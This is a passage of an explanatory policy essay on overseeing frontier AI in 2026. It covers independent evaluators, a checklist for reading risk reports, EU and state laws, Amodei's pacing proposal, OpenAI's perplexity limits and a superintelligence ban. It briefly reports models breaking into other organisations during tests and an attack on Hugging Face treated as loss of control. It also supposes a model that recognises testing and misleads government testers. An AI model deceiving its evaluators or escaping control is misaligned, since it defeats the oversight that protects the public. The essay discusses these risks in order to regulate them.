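In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control by the company, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic disputed that this described all its negotiations, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. Under the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, it can't veto METR's reports, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

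Redactions can still remove the evidence for a finding. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so they will at least know that evidence is missing.

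Companies may also want time to fix problems before assessors publish them. OpenAI's principles for assessors include this, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but it needs a deadline. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days.

METR has already published one clearly unfavourable review. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's weaker models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report doesn't adequately support this. This is a serious criticism of the safety argument, though not a finding that the model is dangerous. Anthropic still gave METR its highest level of access in October, an encouraging sign that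 a critical evaluator can keep its access. However, METR had no power to make Anthropic withdraw a model or produce a better argument.

Transluce has a more direct route to people who can delay a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has that power, will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, including those about internal models that the public won't see. Transluce's published terms don't require the committee to act on the findings or to explain why it didn't.

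Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. Two of the three people OpenAI fired on 1 October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak had been the technical contact for investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may hear less from them, whatever the reason for the firings.

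### A checklist for reading a risk report

- Which models does the report cover? Compare their names and the test dates with the developer's release announcements, and look for any mention of models that only staff can use.
- Did the developer set its limits before it saw the results? Find the version of its safety framework that was in force when testing began, and compare the wording.
- Does the report explain the tests well enough to interpret them? Look for the number of runs, the tools the model had and the score that would have triggered new safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that can serve as a guide.
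- What did outside reviewers conclude? Read the review on the reviewer's own website, including any list of refused requests and redactions.
- Who paid the reviewer? Check its funding statement, then search for other business between the two organisations.
- Does the report include the incidents that other people know about? Compare it with victims' announcements and court filings. California's complaint, for instance, alleges far more losses of control at OpenAI than the company had made public.
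- Did any finding change what the company did? Look for a postponed launch or a withheld feature, and check whether the company kept the promises in its previous report.

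## Making the same rules bind every developer

If every frontier developer has to wait six weeks before a large training run, the most careful one keeps its lead, because its rivals wait too. A voluntary promise can't make rivals wait. The rule still has drawbacks, since customers get new models later and any developer it doesn't cover gains ground.

Breaking the rule also has to cost more than obeying it. Suppose skipping a required delay would earn a developer $1 billion, and regulators detect half of such breaches. A fine then costs the developer half its face value on average, so it must exceed $2 billion to make skipping the delay unprofitable. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of detection to 90%, a fine of just over $1.1 billion would be enough.

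### What the law already requires

The European Union and several American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. The first three in force or about to take effect compare like this:

| Law | Developers with the fullest duties | Main duties | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, maintain security, report serious incidents | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
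| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds as California | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

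Illinois also passed a law, SB 315, in early 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. Anthropic supported all three laws.

A developer with annual revenue of $67 billion, about four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, would face a maximum European penalty of roughly $2 billion. It would take in enough revenue to cover California's $1 million penalty in about eight minutes. The state laws therefore depend mostly on publicity and on companies' wish to be seen obeying the law.

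California law makes voluntary promises more binding, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework also breaks the law. But developers write their own frameworks, and can weaken them as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. The law also counts loss of control as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, so the attack on Hugging Face would have to qualify on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

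Neither California nor New York lets a regulator block a dangerous model before release. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw one, but the EU's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market. A model that a company only trains and uses internally in America could cause an accident without being subject to those duties. According to Tom's Hardware, critics of the EU's AI Act complain that it delays Europeans' access to the newest models.

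Congress could still override (preempt) the state laws, as the White House asked it to do in a four-page policy framework in March 2026. *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (Chilson, 2026) defends the request, arguing that companies can't easily follow new duties that differ from state to state. Amodei instead wants a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas.

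### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes four layers of oversight that rely on the industry regulating itself. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

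The accord covers more of the leading American developers than any company's own promise, and Altman has used it as a basis for proposing common limits. But signatories face no fine for breaking it. An executive order from June has the same weakness. It created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

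### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News lists its five parts:

- Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or testers it licenses, would test and audit models. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
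- Independent evaluators would get access close to an employee's.
- After a large advance in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait.
- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety standards, and the authorities could stop training or use until they did.

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to airliners and asked for the government to have the power to block or reverse their release. By November he wanted it to be able to stop training and internal use too. This broader power is much better suited to the accidents of 2026, since most of the trouble happened before any customer had the model.

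The waiting period differs from the rest because it doesn't depend on a test result. A regulator who can't tell whether a model is dangerous can still check that researchers haven't used it to improve the next one. The wait is meant to give people time to study the model before it helps build something they understand even less. The Straits Times reports that Amodei thinks even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting on the next generation, which is why Anthropic began with the shorter wait it adopted voluntarily.

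The other parts of the law need more detail. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports required risk assessments but asks who would audit them, who would decide what they must contain, and what would happen if they were inadequate. He has similar doubts about required testing, which may change little because the major developers already test their models. The most important part of the law is therefore the power to block, along with the evidence that would justify using it.

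### OpenAI's shared limits

Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI's reason is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This goes further than asking developers to make each model safe, because a developer might have to stop even after its alignment work had succeeded.

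The perplexity thresholds described earlier are part of the same proposal, which would require every developer to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing a threshold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the idea in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in late November and published OpenAI's own scores.

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, the logarithm of perplexity. Suppose a line of code has four tokens, or pieces of text, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these numbers:

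(0.105 + 0.693 + 0.223 + 2.303) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.83

Perplexity is e^0.83, or about 2.3. The model did about as well as one that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 ÷ 2.3, or about 44%. Most of the score comes from the last token, which the model gave a probability of only 0.1. If a better model gave that token a probability of 0.2, log-perplexity would fall to 0.66.

OpenAI evaluates its models mainly by how well they predict its own internal code, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, the typical probability a model gives the correct token rises from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76 and 50% at 0.69. These increases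 are small compared with the changes in ability linked to them, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. He fears that, as early as 2027, AI could produce so many improvements in pretraining so quickly that safety research could not keep up.

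### Doubts about perplexity

Pachocki himself raises four problems. One is that scores from different developers are hard to compare, partly because they train on different mixtures of text. Scores also depend on how the software splits text into tokens. In the four-token example, the model gave the whole line a probability of 0.036. If another company's software split the same line into three tokens and its model gave the line the same probability, that model's log-perplexity would be 1.11 instead of 0.83, although it predicted the text equally well.

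Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's tokens. thezvi reports the model's score as 0.819 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens, which would solve the counting problem. Companies would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

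Perplexity also doesn't measure any task that people care about. How well a model predicts a line of code doesn't show whether it could attack a power station, so developers would still need to test directly for dangerous abilities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy.

The most damaging problem is that perplexity doesn't capture progress made after pretraining. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. The company's models became far more capable in that time. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

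Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Moving from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but only 17% if it is 0.3. A limit of 0.68 could therefore mean a very large advance or a modest one.

A perplexity limit would still have an advantage over the computing thresholds in existing laws because it would account for gains in efficiency. Developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of operations, so a fixed computing limit gradually allows more capable models. Perplexity seems most useful as an additional warning sign, with direct tests to catch what it misses.

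Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. Without those details, a developer that kept to the limit would still have to trust its rivals to do the same.

### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the proposal would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules and begun reviewing models. The department could supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

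The bill's definition is broader than its title suggests. It covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On a strict reading, the part about matching human performance might apply to products already on sale. Congress would need to define the range of tasks and which people to compare the systems with, or companies and courts would argue about both for years.

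| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Federal law, with states free to go further | Shared standards | Federal law and international agreements |
| What would stop development | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for a model's capability | Reaching a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | The ban itself; for other advanced AI, a pause until rules exist |
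| Who could stop it | Government, through a defined procedure | Not specified | A new federal department |
| Consequence of a breach | Blocked training, use or release; existing liability | Not specified | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |

The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety department. It also describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress, where less sweeping proposals had already struggled. President Trump has refused to slow AI down and could veto any of these bills.

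### Would the largest companies control the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the regulator that is supposed to restrain them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed the company for state rules that he said were hurting start-ups.

The argument is serious because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can pay for lawyers, secure data centres and months of tests, while a new competitor may run out of money waiting for approval. Officials also need experts to write technical rules, and many of those experts work for the companies being regulated. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that Anthropic has financial and personal ties to the wider AI safety movement, and predicts that supposedly independent auditors will give the company influence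 over competitors.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, shares the concern about competition. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) warns that large incumbents could control the market, but supports a national transparency standard and protection against catastrophic cyber risks. The firm disagrees with Amodei mainly about which further duties are worth the loss of competition.

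Thresholds partly address the objection. California and New York impose their fullest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so an ordinary start-up doesn't face them. Amodei's waiting period would also most affect whichever developer was making the largest advances, often Anthropic. But a small company below the threshold can still build a dangerous model. Thresholds also don't stop a friendly auditor from approving the company that helped to train its staff. To reduce that risk, a government could assign auditors itself, pay them from a levy on all frontier developers, and bar them from working for those developers soon afterwards.

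Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better evidence than Amodei's essays do. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who agrees with many of the essay's proposals. He points out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock proposes a fair test, in which someone writes the strong bill Amodei describes and sees whether Anthropic supports it.

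### Who restrains the officials?

Officials could abuse a power to block dangerous AI. Suppose a company refuses to build a surveillance tool for the government, and officials then keep finding reasons to extend the waiting period for its next model, while a rival that cooperates gets approval at once. The public might never know whether safety was the reason, because the evidence about both models would be secret. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, makes this objection in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), complaining that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it off.

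Amodei addressed the problem in June by proposing that the power cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His November proposal keeps a defined procedure, but according to Hot Air's summary, the tests would also cover "other national-security risks". That wording would make it easier for officials to justify a decision they had made for political reasons.

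A legislature could make it harder for officials to abuse the power to stop a model by requiring written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a court, which could review secret evidence in private. It could also have independent testers establish the facts before an official decides. These protections would slow the government down in an emergency, so an official might need the power to stop a model for a few weeks before the full procedure begins. Officials could still abuse these powers, but governments already hold comparable ones over aircraft and medicines, and courts can overturn abuses of those powers.

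A president who wants to win an AI race could also abuse the system by approving everything. Strong state laws would help in that case, because one federal office could not waive them.

### Would China simply overtake?

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refuses to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". American law doesn't bind a developer in Beijing. If China built the most powerful systems first, the United States would have given up its influence over how people use them, and the world might be less safe as a result.

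In the earlier example, a 90-day wait sets a developer back 18 days if each new model speeds up research by 25%. Four waits a year would set it back 72 days. If each new model instead doubled the speed of research, the annual loss would be 180 days, about the whole American lead at the low end of Amodei's estimate. Real developers would have fewer waits because they also spend time on training. Still, the rule would slow developers the most in a period of rapid self-improvement, when governments would be most afraid of losing.

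Amodei answers that the United States can slow China in other ways, especially by restricting advanced chips and protecting American models from theft. thezvi agrees and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows. This approach is reasonable while the lead lasts, but it complicates cooperation. Alberto quotes *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly.

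Chinese developers are also doing more about safety than the objection assumes. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites a study of 857 model releases up to September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, however, Tencent has published an 81-page report with outside tests of frontier risks, and Moonshot has reduced the hacking abilities of a new model. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle. These are early steps, and outsiders have little evidence of how well they work, but they weaken the claim that China would ignore any safety rule the United States adopted.

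### Is pacing too weak?

Many of Amodei's critics think he asks for too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, says the waiting periods would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. A developer could use its models freely after 90 days and keep using older ones until then. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna calls for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties.

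Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case. Nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do in future, so an agency could approve a dangerous one in good faith. The developer would then continue with government approval, and the public might be less alert than before. A model that recognises when it is being tested could mislead government testers as easily as the company's own.

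A ban on superintelligence has part of the same problem, because regulators can't enforce it without measuring whether a system is superintelligent. But lawmakers could set the limit well below superintelligence and use several crude measures, such as computing power and perplexity, so that an error in one would matter less. This would prevent some harmless progress but leave a larger margin of safety.

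Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China. If he would still refuse, his case depends mostly on his belief that safe development is possible, and the evidence for that is much less settled.

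A legislator who shares the critics' fears could still find Amodei's plan a useful start if the law includes a working power to stop training. The plan would be a bad deal if Congress removed that power, overrode state laws and kept only the reporting requirements.

### What liability can add

Liability law makes a company pay for harm that it causes, which reduces the externality at the root of the problem. In the earlier invented budget example, the developer bore a tenth of the damage from a disaster. If courts made it bear half, the same formula would give

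s = ln 10 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.23

or 23% of its money spent on safety instead of 7%, and the chance of disaster would fall from 10% to 2%. No official would have to choose the budget or inspect the laboratory.

Hyperdimensional's October 2025 proposal, *Be It Enacted*, would rely on mandatory transparency and existing liability law, and would block some kinds of state AI law for three years. This approach lets courts adapt to harms that legislators didn't foresee and leaves companies free to experiment. It has become harder to defend since models began breaking into other organisations during tests.

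Lawsuits are slow, and victims have to prove what caused the harm. If a criminal used three companies' models, a court might struggle to divide the blame. Nobody can collect full damages from a bankrupt company, or any damages after a catastrophe that destroys the courts. Amodei therefore wants both regulation and liability. Companies would pay when they failed to take reasonable care, and obeying the regulations would not by itself protect them. That last condition gives developers a reason to fix dangers that the regulator has missed.

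### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI privately agreed to postpone their next models, customers would have to keep paying for old ones, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel even if its purpose was safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

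Companies can share safety research or announce their own limits with less legal risk, provided they don't use the arrangement to fix prices or divide customers. A joint promise not to build models below a certain perplexity, where lower scores mean better text prediction, would be harder to defend because it restricts the quality of what they sell. Congress could solve this by setting the limit in law, or by allowing narrow safety agreements under public supervision. Without supervision, an agreement that begins with dangerous models could spread to ordinary products that threaten only the companies' profits.

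In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another to do so, gain more when all cooperate, lose more when none do, lose little by cooperating when others don't, and gain little by cheating when others cooperate. A law with inspections and large fines improves most of these conditions. The voluntary accord improves trust a little, but a company that keeps its word while others cheat still loses ground.

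### Talks between the United States and China

No American or European law can bind every developer, so the two countries with the leading companies would eventually need an agreement. In September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a sensible place to begin because it doesn't require either country to slow AI development, and both benefit from learning that an attack came from a runaway agent and was not an act of war.

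Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again at the November summit in Shenzhen. Thorbecke reports that China, in its account of the meeting, called for keeping AI "always under human control", and that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. None of this limits which AI systems either country may train.

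A limit would need inspections, and each government would fear that inspectors might steal its models or learn about its military. The two countries could start with tests that reveal less, such as an agreed set of safety evaluations on released models, and exchange the results. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that recursive self-improvement requires international cooperation, so at least one leading Chinese developer sees a reason to cooperate. A shared waiting period would be a harder next step because a developer can use a model inside a closed data centre without outsiders noticing.
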